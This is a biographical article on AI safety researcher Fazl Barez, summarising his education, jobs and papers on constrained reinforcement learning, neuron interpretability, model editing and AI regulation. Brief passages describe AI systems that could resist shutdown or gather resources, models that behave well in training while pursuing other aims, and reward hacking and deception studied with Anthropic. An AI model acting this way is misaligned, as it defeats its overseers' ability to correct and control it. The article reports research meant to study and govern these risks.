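# Fazl Barez: career from applied machine learning to interpretability research at Oxford

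## What did Fazl Barez study and work on before AI safety?

Fazl Barez is a senior researcher at the University of Oxford who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab (TSG Lab) in Information Engineering. According to his Oxford staff profile, *Fazl Barez*, he studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks there and how to make advanced AI more transparent, reliable and controllable. He came to the field through economics, statistics, data science at a bank and a doctorate at a robotics centre. He also directed research at the AI safety organisation Apart Research.

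A few terms recur throughout his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers called parameters. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour; in mechanistic interpretability, they look for the explanation in the model's internal computations. A neuron is one unit of a neural network, and its activation is a number that depends on the input. A concept is a kind of content, such as place names, that a model represents internally and that researchers try to locate or remove. Model editing means changing a trained model's parameters to alter a particular fact or behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model while keeping the rest.

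### Degrees

Barez took a BA with honours in economics, an MSc in statistics and then a PhD in AI, according to an older version of his homepage, which doesn't give the universities or years. A sports performance scholarship paid part of his BA fees, and another award paid all of his MSc fees. For the PhD, he had a full studentship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder.

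Barez's doctorate is the best-documented part of his background before AI safety. He joined the EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems, which Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh run together within the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics. His name first appears in the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Annual Review 2018/2019*, among the 16 students of the 2019 cohort, none of whom had a project yet. The reviews for 2019/20 and 2020/21 list his project as "Constrained Machine Learning for Interpretability and Robustness". He was still on the student list in the *Annual Review 2021/2022*, which has figures up to 30 September 2022.

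Some of the robotics centre's research was related to interpretability. Its central theme, "Safe Interaction", covered explainable AI, verification and deep reinforcement learning, as well as prosthetics and underwater vehicles. Students held four-year funded places, began with two semesters of taught courses, and graduated with a joint PhD from the two universities. On a later homepage, Barez also lists work as a tutor and lab demonstrator on Edinburgh's courses in reinforcement learning and introductory applied machine learning in 2019 and 2020.

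The profiles published by Barez and his employers don't give his thesis title, his supervisors or the year he received his PhD. In 2023 he gave a talk at the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, and his programme entry in *Interpretability for Safety and Alignment* still described him as a PhD student. His older homepage, where the latest news item dates from December 2023, lists him as already holding the degree. He probably finished in 2023 or soon after, which fits a four-year PhD place that began in autumn 2019.

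One conflicting account, The Org's *Fazl Barez*, is a business directory entry that lists a PhD in machine learning from Oxford, a "CDT" in AI from Edinburgh and an MSc in mathematical and statistical sciences from Glasgow. The Oxford PhD is almost certainly a mistake. A CDT is a centre for doctoral training, not a qualification, and CSER's *Fazl Barez*, his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics as the source of his PhD. Barez was a visiting doctoral student at Oxford, and the Foresight programme described him as "PhD student Edinburgh/Oxford", so a compiler could easily have picked the wrong university. The Glasgow master's may well be right, but neither Barez nor Oxford names a university for it, and the directory is weak evidence given its error about the doctorate.

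### Jobs in industry

In *Fazl Barez*, a first-person profile from the Foresight Institute, Barez says he worked as a data scientist at RBS and at The Data Lab, a Scottish innovation centre, but gives no dates for either job. On his homepage he calls the bank NatWest Group, the name that the Royal Bank of Scotland Group took in 2020. He says he worked there on a finance tool for managing budgets and forecasting economic scenarios. This work used his training in economics and statistics.

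Barez later interned at the two technology companies, both during his doctorate, according to the dates in the Foresight profile. From July 2020 to February 2021 he was a research intern at Huawei Research Labs, working on "spatial recommender systems" (recommender systems are software that picks out items a user may want). On his homepages he calls the Huawei systems "safe" instead of "spatial". From September 2021 to April 2022 he was an applied science intern at Amazon, where he worked on interpretability.

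Later descriptions make these roles sound more senior. CSER writes of "research scientist positions at Amazon and Huawei", and on his later homepage Barez calls himself a former researcher at both. The internship titles are more credible because Barez gave them himself, with months attached, while he was still a student, and stays of seven or eight months are normal for a doctoral placement. The centre's own review for 2021/22 lists internships for six students, one of them at Amazon, and none for Barez, but this does not settle the matter because nothing suggests that the list was meant to be complete.

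During the same years, Barez also worked on a smaller applied data project outside companies. He lists himself as second of seven authors on a 2021 report about the UK Government Web Archive, which preserves copies of official websites. The team wanted to test algorithms that find documents by topic and to track how topics on government sites change over time.

### System III: logical rules for a learning agent

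*System III* (Barez, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2023) proposes a reinforcement learning method that is a concrete example of the "constrained machine learning" in his project title. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. This is unsafe when errors cause real harm, as when a self-driving car would have to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them.

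The method's name refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). The fast part is a neural network, and the slow part is a set of rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every object, the distance to it is at least a given amount".

An expert starts by writing such a rule as a formula φ(s), which is true or false of any state s. For parking between two cars it might be

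φ(s) = for every object *i*: lb ≤ ‖s − object*ᵢ*‖

where the double bars stand for distance and lb is the smallest distance allowed. When the agent then picks an action, another network, the forward model, takes the current state and the action and predicts the next state. The forward model learns by shrinking the squared difference between its predictions and the states that actually follow. The program checks the rule against the predicted state and pays the agent a bonus of 1 if the rule holds there and 0 if it does not. The agent's total reward is this bonus plus whatever the environment pays, so over time it drifts towards actions whose predicted results obey the rule. Both networks train together, on the objective

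minimise −λ · E[Σ γ · r] + β · L

in which r is the total reward at each step, γ discounts rewards that come later, L is the forward model's error, and λ and β set the balance. The authors used λ = 0.15 and β = 0.3.

Barez and colleagues wanted a method that could be easily reused across problems. Earlier methods wrote the constraints into the loss function, the formula that a network minimises in training, which can take heavy engineering for each new problem. A bonus on the reward can be added to any existing reinforcement learning algorithm. However, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, the bonus is only as good as the forward model, and a forward model is least accurate early in training, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous. The agent can also still break the rule if doing so earns enough reward from the environment. And although Barez and colleagues write of measuring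 the degree to which a constraint holds, their formula gives either the full bonus or none, so an agent just inside the limit earns the same bonus as one far inside it.

They illustrate the idea with a robot on a slippery 20-by-20 grid. The robot has to cross a bridge with unsafe cells on either side, and it moves where it intends 85% of the time and to a random neighbouring cell otherwise. A rule that requires the robot to keep some distance from the unsafe cells changes how highly it values the cells near them.

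The first proper test was Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The rule required the cart's position and the pole's angle to stay within set bounds. To make learning harder, the researchers withheld the reward and gave it in a lump every few steps. Training ran for a million time steps. Every 400 steps, they saved the model and evaluated it for 1,000 steps without further learning. They averaged the scores, which can reach 500, over ten copies of the model. They concluded that even this simple rule made exploration safer and learning faster. However, they published the results only as curves, without numerical final scores or violation counts, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

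The figures come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards, pillars, movable vases and moving obstacles. Barez and colleagues compared System III with two widely used algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with "Lagrangian" versions of both, which add a penalty that adapts as the agent breaks the constraints. The averages cover three kinds of robot, with three random seeds per environment, and the maximum score is 1.

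| Method | Constraints kept | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| System III | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| TRPO | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| PPO | 0.16 | 1.0 |

System III lost a quarter of the return and satisfied the constraints 95% of the time. The table's PPO-Lagrangian row needs correcting, because the paper's results for the individual robots average about 0.53 for return and 0.65 for constraint satisfaction, not 0.15 and 0.83. With the corrected numbers, System III's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian is larger on safety and smaller on return, and it still beats both Lagrangian methods on both measures.

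In Safety Gym, System III trained on the bonus alone, with the environment's own reward switched off. The bonus formula covered closeness to the goal as well as distance from hazards. The expert who wrote it therefore described the whole task, and that description accounts for part of the good result. Writing such a description is easy enough for a robot course, but for city driving it would be most of the effort.

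In the conclusion, the authors present the method as a contribution to "outer alignment", the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want. They leave others to address "inner alignment", the problem of whether the trained system pursues that objective. By 2023, then, Barez was using AI safety terms to describe control engineering work.

### Reinforcement learning and trading papers

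Barez had a smaller role in two earlier papers on reinforcement learning. *ED2* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is about world models, such as System III's forward model, which are learned simulations of the environment that an agent can use to plan or practise. A world model is usually a single network trained to predict everything. *ED2* splits the environment's behaviour into several "sub-dynamics", according to how each part responds to the agent's actions, and models them separately, which substantially improved the performance of existing algorithms. It splits by individual dimensions of the state, such as a single joint, and leaves splitting by whole objects to future work. *PMIC* (2022) uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to improve collaboration between several agents that learn together.

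The publication list on Barez's homepage places him after the first five of ED2's ten authors and of PMIC's eleven. In this field the first authors have normally done most of the work, so the two papers reveal little about his own ideas. They do show who he worked with, including Tianpei Yang and Hongyao Tang, who are near the front of both author lists. Among the work most closely related to System III, Barez, Hasanbeig and Abate discuss a method for guiding agents with fuzzy rules, and three of its authors also worked on ED2.

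Barez also continued to work on finance. In *Exploring the Advantages of Transformers for High-Frequency Trading*, a preprint dated 28 February 2023, Barez, Bilokon and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the price of Bitcoin up to a few seconds ahead. Barez was first author and listed his Edinburgh affiliation; the other three were at Imperial College London. They adapted the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to the order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Their version, the HFformer, ignores signals below a threshold that it learns in training. It also replaces the transformer's step-by-step output stage with a simple linear one, which brought most of the improvement in accuracy.

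The comparison model was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. The LSTM predicted better when both models were trained on 80,000 snapshots of the order book, but the HFformer improved relative to it as the training set grew to 600,000. The researchers then tested both models, trained on data from June 2022, in a simulation of two days' trading in July, buying or selling 0.1 bitcoin at a time. When each model traded on a single forecast, the HFformer lost 10.42 USDT, a token worth about a dollar, and the LSTM lost 32.54. When a trade required five forecasts for slightly different horizons to agree, the HFformer made 138.78 USDT and the LSTM made 85.71.

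The new design, the HFformer, ranked ahead, but its profit was tiny. It made 138.78 USDT over 10,976 trades, or little more than a cent a trade, on positions worth over 2,000 dollars at that summer's prices. The simulation charged no fees, which the authors defend as realistic for this pair on Binance, but a fee of 0.001% would have wiped out the gain. It also ignored the effect of the trader's own orders on the market. Barez and colleagues list both omissions and the two-day window among the study's limitations, and advise testing the strategies without real money first.

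## How did he move into AI safety, and what did he do at Apart Research?

Barez moved into AI safety during his doctorate, partly through two groups he helped start in Edinburgh. In his Foresight Institute profile, written after his Amazon internship ended in April 2022, he says he co-founded Effective Altruism Edinburgh and AI Safety Hub Edinburgh (AISHED). By then he was only a senior adviser to the first group, but was helping to run AISHED and Apart Research.

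Effective altruists use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many consider advanced AI one of the gravest risks to humanity. According to EA Edinburgh's *What is Effective Altruism?*, students at the University of Edinburgh run the local group, which is also open to non-students. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh focuses more narrowly on helping its members gain the skills for AI safety research and supporting their own research. It runs a weekly discussion group, an introductory course and talks by outside researchers. The earliest talk on its website is from October 2022, when David Krueger spoke about whether deep learning systems can generalise safely. Victoria Krakovna, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, all well known in the field, spoke over the following months. The website doesn't list the hub's founders, so the evidence that Barez helped start it is his own statement.

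On his older homepage, Barez also lists himself as a PhD affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks to humanity until it closed in 2024. He gives no dates for the affiliation.

Barez doesn't explain in any of these profiles why he moved into AI safety. He comes closest in his current profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, where he writes that he cares about "preserving human agency" and that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning how they work and where they could go wrong. He wrote this as an established Oxford researcher, so it's weak evidence of what motivated him as a student. The change was probably gradual, since his doctoral project already had interpretability and robustness in its title, and by 2022 System III had appeared at a machine learning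 safety workshop.

### Apart Research

Apart Research trains newcomers to AI safety by having them do research. In a funding application for the first half of 2024, it described two programmes. In a research sprint, people around the world spend a weekend on a small project, online or at a local site, and submit whatever they have by the end. The Apart Lab fellowship was online and lasted three to six months. Apart chose fellows partly for the skills they had shown in a sprint. It gave them deadlines, internal peer review and mentors, and expected them to be first authors of their own papers.

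In a fuller application, Apart Research reports running 19 sprints since November 2022, with 1,248 participants and 209 projects. Far fewer projects had become papers. Ten of the 24 fellows in 2023 had finished their research, and conferences or workshops had accepted three of the resulting papers. Elsewhere in the application, Apart says its fellows published six papers that year. Apart's main success story from this period is Alex Foote, a data scientist with a master's degree. After he took part in an interpretability sprint, Apart helped him develop his project, and he became lead author of the first Neuron to Graph paper.

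The dates of Barez's titles at Apart are approximate. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists Apart as his first affiliation in April 2023, ahead of Edinburgh and Oxford. On his older homepage, from about the end of 2023, he calls himself co-director and head of research. Apart's shorter funding application names Esben Kran as director, Barez as "Co-director & Research Director" and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as research lead. The fuller application covers the same six months but names only Kran and Hoelscher-Obermaier as leaders, the latter as co-director. Mentoring Club's *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier* also gives Hoelscher-Obermaier that title, and in it he says he is responsible for Apart Lab. Neither application is dated, but Barez most likely gave up the co-directorship around the start of 2024. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez* lists "Co-Director and Advisor" among his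 past roles, so he no longer seems to have a formal position at Apart.

Apart has kept the same basic model. In a fundraising post for 2026, it describes a path from weekend hackathons through a development stage called Studio to a fellowship. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey is now chief executive, and the organisation has "incubated" over 100 researchers, according to Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*. Apart's main fellowship is now in person and full time, and lasts six to eight weeks. The organisation has had trouble getting funding. It says in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that the Long-Term Future Fund rated its bid highly but couldn't afford it, and that an organisation like Apart depends on large grants from Open Philanthropy.

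### Neuron to Graph

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron in a language model does by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. This is slow, and it's easy to see a simple pattern when the real behaviour is more complicated. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated the work and added a way to score the result. Foote was the first of six authors and Barez the last, which is usually the senior researcher's place.

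Their method, N2G for short, is easiest to follow on a single neuron. One neuron in their test model activates on the word "except" when a word such as "everyone" comes before it. N2G would deal with it as follows (the phrases are illustrative):

1. The program collects the 20 texts from the model's training data on which the neuron activates most strongly. Each is 1,024 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. Ten texts go into building the graph and ten into testing it.
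2. It cuts each text down. It finds the token with the highest activation, here "except", and drops everything after it, since the model reads from left to right. Starting from "except" alone, it adds back the earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text. A whole page might shrink to "thanked everyone except".
3. It replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank and measures how far the activation falls. A token's importance is 1 − (activation with the blank ÷ original activation), so a token that the neuron can't do without scores close to 1. Here "everyone" would score high and "thanked" low.
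4. It tries substitutes for the important tokens. DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts words that would fit in place of "everyone", perhaps "nobody" or "all". The program runs each new phrase through the original model and keeps those that still produce at least half the activation.
5. It turns every surviving phrase into a path that starts at "except" and runs backwards. Important tokens get their own nodes, and unimportant ones become wildcards that match anything. The end of each path stores the neuron's activation as a fraction of its maximum.
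6. It runs the graph on the ten unseen texts. Wherever "except" occurs, the program looks for a path that matches the preceding words. If it finds one, it predicts the stored activation, and otherwise it predicts zero.

Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They measured precision, the share of predicted firings that happened, and recall, the share of real firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. For comparison, they built two lookup tables from the same ten texts. One stored every token that had activated the neuron, whatever the context, and the other stored each token together with the five before it.

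| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Single-token table F1 | Token-with-context table F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G had the best F1 score in every layer, but by the last layer well over half of its predicted firings were wrong. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to a few particular words in narrow contexts, which a graph of exact words can represent. Later neurons more often respond to abstract ideas, and ten texts contain only some of the ways to express an idea. The test was also fairly easy. The ten unseen texts were among the 20 that activated the neuron most, so the scores don't cover weaker activations. The researchers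 also chose a model designed to encourage each neuron to have a single meaning, which makes neurons easier to describe.

However, building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took only about 48 hours on one graphics card, and researchers could then search the graphs. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appeared as both context and trigger, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of almost any kind. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%.

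### OpenAI's use of the method

A year later, OpenAI researchers used an improved version of N2G to study sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 and needed ways to judge whether such features had simple explanations.

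An earlier automated score used GPT-4 to predict activations from a written explanation, and it rewarded recall far more than precision. For example, one feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so Gao and colleagues used N2G instead. For each feature, they found the shortest phrase that still activated it, tested which tokens they could replace with wildcards, and checked whether the phrase's position in the text mattered. They used up to 16 activations to build each graph and another 16 to measure recall. They don't describe a step for trying substitute words.

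They found that features were easiest to describe in autoencoders that had many features but kept few active. Graphs for their own design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, had more than 1.5 times the recall of graphs for an older design, with slightly lower precision. In a test on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they replaced the features' real values with the graphs' predictions. This preserved more of the model's performance than explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. But the quality of individual graphs varied widely. One had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Gao and colleagues say they used N2G because it took little compute to run, and that it captures only very simple patterns.

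On his later homepage, Barez describes N2G as "adopted by OpenAI to evaluate sparse autoencoders". This fairly describes how OpenAI's 2024 paper used N2G, although it was one of several measures there and the paper's authors called their use of it "an initial exploration". The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Fazl Barez* claims more broadly that leading AI labs, including OpenAI, have adopted his research. The OpenAI paper doesn't support that broader claim.

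Researchers have since relied more on language models to write explanations in plain English. A typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is too many to inspect by hand, and the models' explanations are often unfaithful. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) sorts the criticisms into three groups. Random or meaningless features can score about as well as real ones. A common scoring method favours recall over precision. An explanation that predicts when a feature activates may not predict what happens when someone changes that feature. The paper adds a fourth problem, that one explanation can fit many different features.

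Foote and colleagues had partly answered the criticism about precision in 2023 by measuring both precision and recall. The point about changing features applies fully to N2G, because its graphs predict when a neuron fires but not how it affects the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats any description of a feature as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including near misses.

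### CounterFact+: side effects of model editing

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), another paper from this period, began at one of Apart's hackathons. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, with Barez as last author, studied what else changes when someone edits a single fact in a model. They used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-2-medium place the Louvre in Rome. After the edit, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt mentioned the Louvre. They called such side effects "loud facts".

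The existing benchmark, CounterFact, did not detect this problem. It comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, and contains 21,919 records of false facts to write into a model. After each edit, researchers test whether facts about similar subjects have stayed the same. Suppose the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French". CounterFact+ uses the same prompt but puts the edited fact in front of it: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English."

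The main score is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested three models, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. ROME changes one layer of the network, MEMIT spreads the change over several, and FT-L is ordinary further training limited to small changes in one layer.

| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
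|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, so the extra sentence is misleading even without editing, and only the gap below the unedited score fairly measures the damage from editing. From the old benchmark to the new one, that gap grew from 4 percentage points to 30 for ROME, from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, and from 4 to 9 for FT-L.

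The researchers also wanted to catch changes to words other than the two competing answers, since the Louvre edit made "Vatican" more likely too. For this they compared the model's predictions for every possible next token before the edit, P(w), and after it, P\*(w):

NKL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero if the edit changed nothing. On GPT-J, switching to CounterFact+ raised the sum about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only about 1.6-fold for FT-L.

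FT-L therefore had the fewest side effects on the new benchmark, but its edits carry over to rephrased questions less well than those of the other two methods. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time and didn't test conversations. Their scores apply to editing methods from 2022 and earlier, on models that are now several generations old.

### Swapped function names in Python

Apart's part in a third 2023 paper was financial. It helped pay for access to OpenAI's models and supported the first author, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, who shared equal credit with Barez. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that a Python programmer can swap the names of two built-in functions in one line:

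`len, print = print, len`

After this line, `print(x)` returns the length of x, and `len(x)` displays x. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub and added a similar swap before each one. They measured whether a model gave a higher probability to the original code, which was now wrong, or to a version with the names exchanged, which was right.

Every model favoured the wrong version every time, whereas random guessing would have been right half the time. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT families, the larger models generally favoured it more strongly, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend, and each family had only a few sizes to compare. Chat models had to choose between the two versions directly. OpenAI's, including GPT-4, were right less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's were right 10–18% of the time.

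Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that language models were unsuitable for tasks that differ statistically from their training data, and that scale alone wouldn't fix this. That was a reasonable judgement of the models of early 2023, but it's a poor guide to current ones. Developers have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them, for instance by rewarding code that passes tests. In *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, a call for a 2026 fellowship, Apart Research describes code generation as increasingly cheap and scalable, and now sees the bottleneck as specifying what a program should do and checking that it does it.

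## Which posts has he held at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere?

Barez has held four successive roles at Oxford, alongside part-time, visiting and honorary roles at Cambridge, RAND, Anthropic and elsewhere. The order of the Oxford roles is clear, but they are hard to date because his profiles mostly list titles without start dates.

### Oxford

Barez was a visiting doctoral student, according to his older Foresight Institute profile, and by about the end of 2023 he had become a research fellow in Oxford's Torr Vision Group. Philip Torr runs the group, which is part of the engineering department and works mainly on computer vision (software that interprets images and video) and on machine learning more generally. On his older homepage, Barez says he led the group's safety research and ran an AI safety reading group at the university. Torr co-wrote several of Barez's papers.

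He next joined the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which studies how governments and other institutions could manage AI. ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, a list of researchers who advise the fellowship's participants, still places him in Torr's group. A Singapore Conference on AI profile dated 26 April 2025 describes him as a senior research fellow leading research within the initiative, so he moved between the dates of the list and the profile.

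His title at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative varies by source. An earlier profile from the initiative lists him as "Senior Postdoctoral Research Fellow", and its staff list has "Technical AI Governance Lead". The Connected Life Summit, an Oxford event, calls him the initiative's technical director. The last two titles probably describe the same job. The initiative's *Technical AI Governance* defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. For example, a rule against dangerous capabilities is of little use unless someone can test a model for them.

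Barez is now a senior researcher and leads the TSG Lab, according to a University of Oxford news item of 13 November 2026. Barez says on his homepage, which has news up to October 2025, that he leads research on technical AI safety and governance, but he doesn't mention a lab, so the lab probably got its name in late 2025 or 2026.

The Oxford Martin School treats the lab as part of the AI Governance Initiative, while Oxford's engineering department places it in Information Engineering, so it is most likely a joint venture. Its two principal investigators are Barez and Robert Trager. According to TSG Lab's *Prof Robert Trager*, Trager also co-directs the initiative and researches how institutions, countries and international bodies could govern AI.

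The TSG Lab lists twelve people: the two principal investigators, two research fellows, four graduate students, three research assistants and a visitor. Five of them are also on the initiative's staff list. The lab says it aims to study how the most advanced AI systems work internally, build tools for governing them and analyse their effects on society. It also appeals for funding on its homepage, calling these questions "too important to be left underfunded".

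The TSG Lab's publication list covers all three aims, with papers on monitoring language models, verifying international AI agreements and taxing AI use to soften its economic effects. But the list goes back to System III in 2022 and includes the papers from Barez's time at Apart Research, so it is partly a record of his own career, and its length is a poor measure of the lab's output.

### The AI Safety and Alignment course

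Barez launched a five-day course at Oxford in October 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*, any Oxford student could attend the morning lectures. The afternoon labs were only for doctoral students in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, a training programme like the one Barez had joined in Edinburgh.

The first day's lectures were on the alignment problem, including the possibility that a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. In the lab, students worked with simple grid worlds in which an agent finds loopholes in its instructions or learns the wrong goal. The second day covered the main methods for training and evaluating models, such as learning from human feedback. The third was about interpretability, with a lab on activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to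 find which ones change the answer. The fourth was about governance, economic effects and military or other dual uses.

Trager, Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda and Joslyn Barnhart, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were due to give guest talks on the Friday. To pass, the doctoral students had to take part in the labs and write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail. The lectures were open, but the course's prerequisites included probability, optimisation and experience of training neural networks.

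Barez is due to teach a second course, Interpretability for AI Safety, in Oxford's Hilary term (January to March) of 2027. It will build on a survey of mechanistic interpretability that he published with Tung-Yu Wu and others in November 2026.

### CSER and "AI Systems of Concern"

Barez has two links to Cambridge, but only one is well documented. The CSER website lists him as a research affiliate, which means he has a recognised connection with the centre but works elsewhere. He was already an affiliate as a doctoral student, and his Oxford staff profile still lists the role.

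*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) also lists Barez under both CSER and Oxford. He was third of four authors, and the other three were all at CSER. The four argue that some characteristics, which they group as "Property X", make an AI system dangerous regardless of who operates it or where. These include acting like an agent in pursuit of goals, planning far ahead and understanding how to gain influence.

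Such a system might resist being switched off or gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Greater capability would make it better at this, and the resources it gained could make it more capable. The danger therefore comes from the combination of high capability and high Property X. Matteucci and colleagues compare this to electricity, where a country can generate a lot of power without much harm to the climate if little of it comes from fossil fuels.

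They conclude that governments should steer developers towards capable systems that are low in Property X. They argue that most of the benefits would remain, because tools for discovering drugs, diagnosing disease or designing fusion reactors don't need goals of their own. The losses would mostly be in autonomous scientific discovery, long-term financial planning and military strategy.

Their proposal for regulation works in stages:

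1. The regulator watches for signs that a system is likely to be highly capable, such as the computing power, data and energy that go into training it.
2. Specialists test only those systems for Property X, since the tests would be costly and intrusive.
3. If a system scores above a set level, its developer has to complete further safety tests and keep audit logs before continuing.
4. Inspectors can interview staff and visit facilities. Because they can't check everything, they use random sampling and remote monitoring, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear sites.

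An independent agency would do this work, so that powerful interests couldn't hide what they were building.

The second stage is the weakest, because Property X has no agreed definition or measure. Matteucci and colleagues offer their own ratings. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, "None/Low", ChatGPT "Low/Medium" and CICERO, Meta's player of the board game Diplomacy, "Medium". Only Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games and control a robot arm, got "High". They expected other experts to agree but didn't test this. Gato's rating is doubtful, since it learned by imitating recorded behaviour and most of its tasks needed little long-range planning. A regulator would struggle to defend a legal threshold based on judgements like these.

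A broader objection is that competition favours agents. In a 2016 essay that Matteucci and colleagues cite, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that can act for itself is worth more than one that only advises, so developers who build tools will lose to those who build agents. Matteucci and colleagues concede that the economic and military incentives are strong, but answer that a powerful state could regulate its own companies, use export controls and persuade other countries to follow, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" campaign helped lead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This assumes a state willing to go first and give up some advantage. Events since 2023 support the objection, as agents are now ordinary commercial products and the TSG Lab's recent publications include a "maturity ladder" for them.

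### David Krueger's research group

The other Cambridge link is to David Krueger, who led a research group in the university's Computational and Biological Learning lab until 2024. On his Cambridge page, Krueger lists the group's subjects as deep learning, AI alignment and AI safety. He is now at the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila.

The only evidence that Barez had a formal affiliation with the Krueger AI Safety Lab is a sentence in his 2024 biography for the ERA Fellowship, which says he is affiliated with CSER "and the Krueger AI Safety Lab at the University of Cambridge". His homepages and Oxford profiles mention CSER but not the lab. Neither *AI Systems of Concern* nor the first Neuron to Graph paper lists the lab among his affiliations, but both date from 2023, so they don't rule out a later connection.

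Barez and Krueger have co-written *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on how models process images and a 2025 paper on machine unlearning. Krueger was also a guest tutor on the Oxford course. Barez was most likely a regular co-author who was loosely or briefly affiliated with the group around 2024, and there is no sign that it ever employed him.

### RAND, the House of Lords and Anthropic

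Barez was also a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, an American non-profit that does research for governments. He listed the fellowship as current on his older homepage, written around the end of 2023, but later profiles list it as a past position. CSER still describes him as a RAND fellow, probably because nobody has updated the page. None of these profiles describes his work there.

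His first documented contribution to British policy was in 2023, when the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, responded to a House of Lords committee's request for evidence on large language models. Barez lists himself as the first of the response's 27 authors, and he says on his later homepage that he "spearheaded" it. His place on the author list supports that, though the response was a collective document submitted in the institute's name.

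His work for Anthropic was closer to his research. The Oxford Martin School lists him as a former research consultant for the company. He says he worked with its alignment team in 2024 and 2025 on deception and on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

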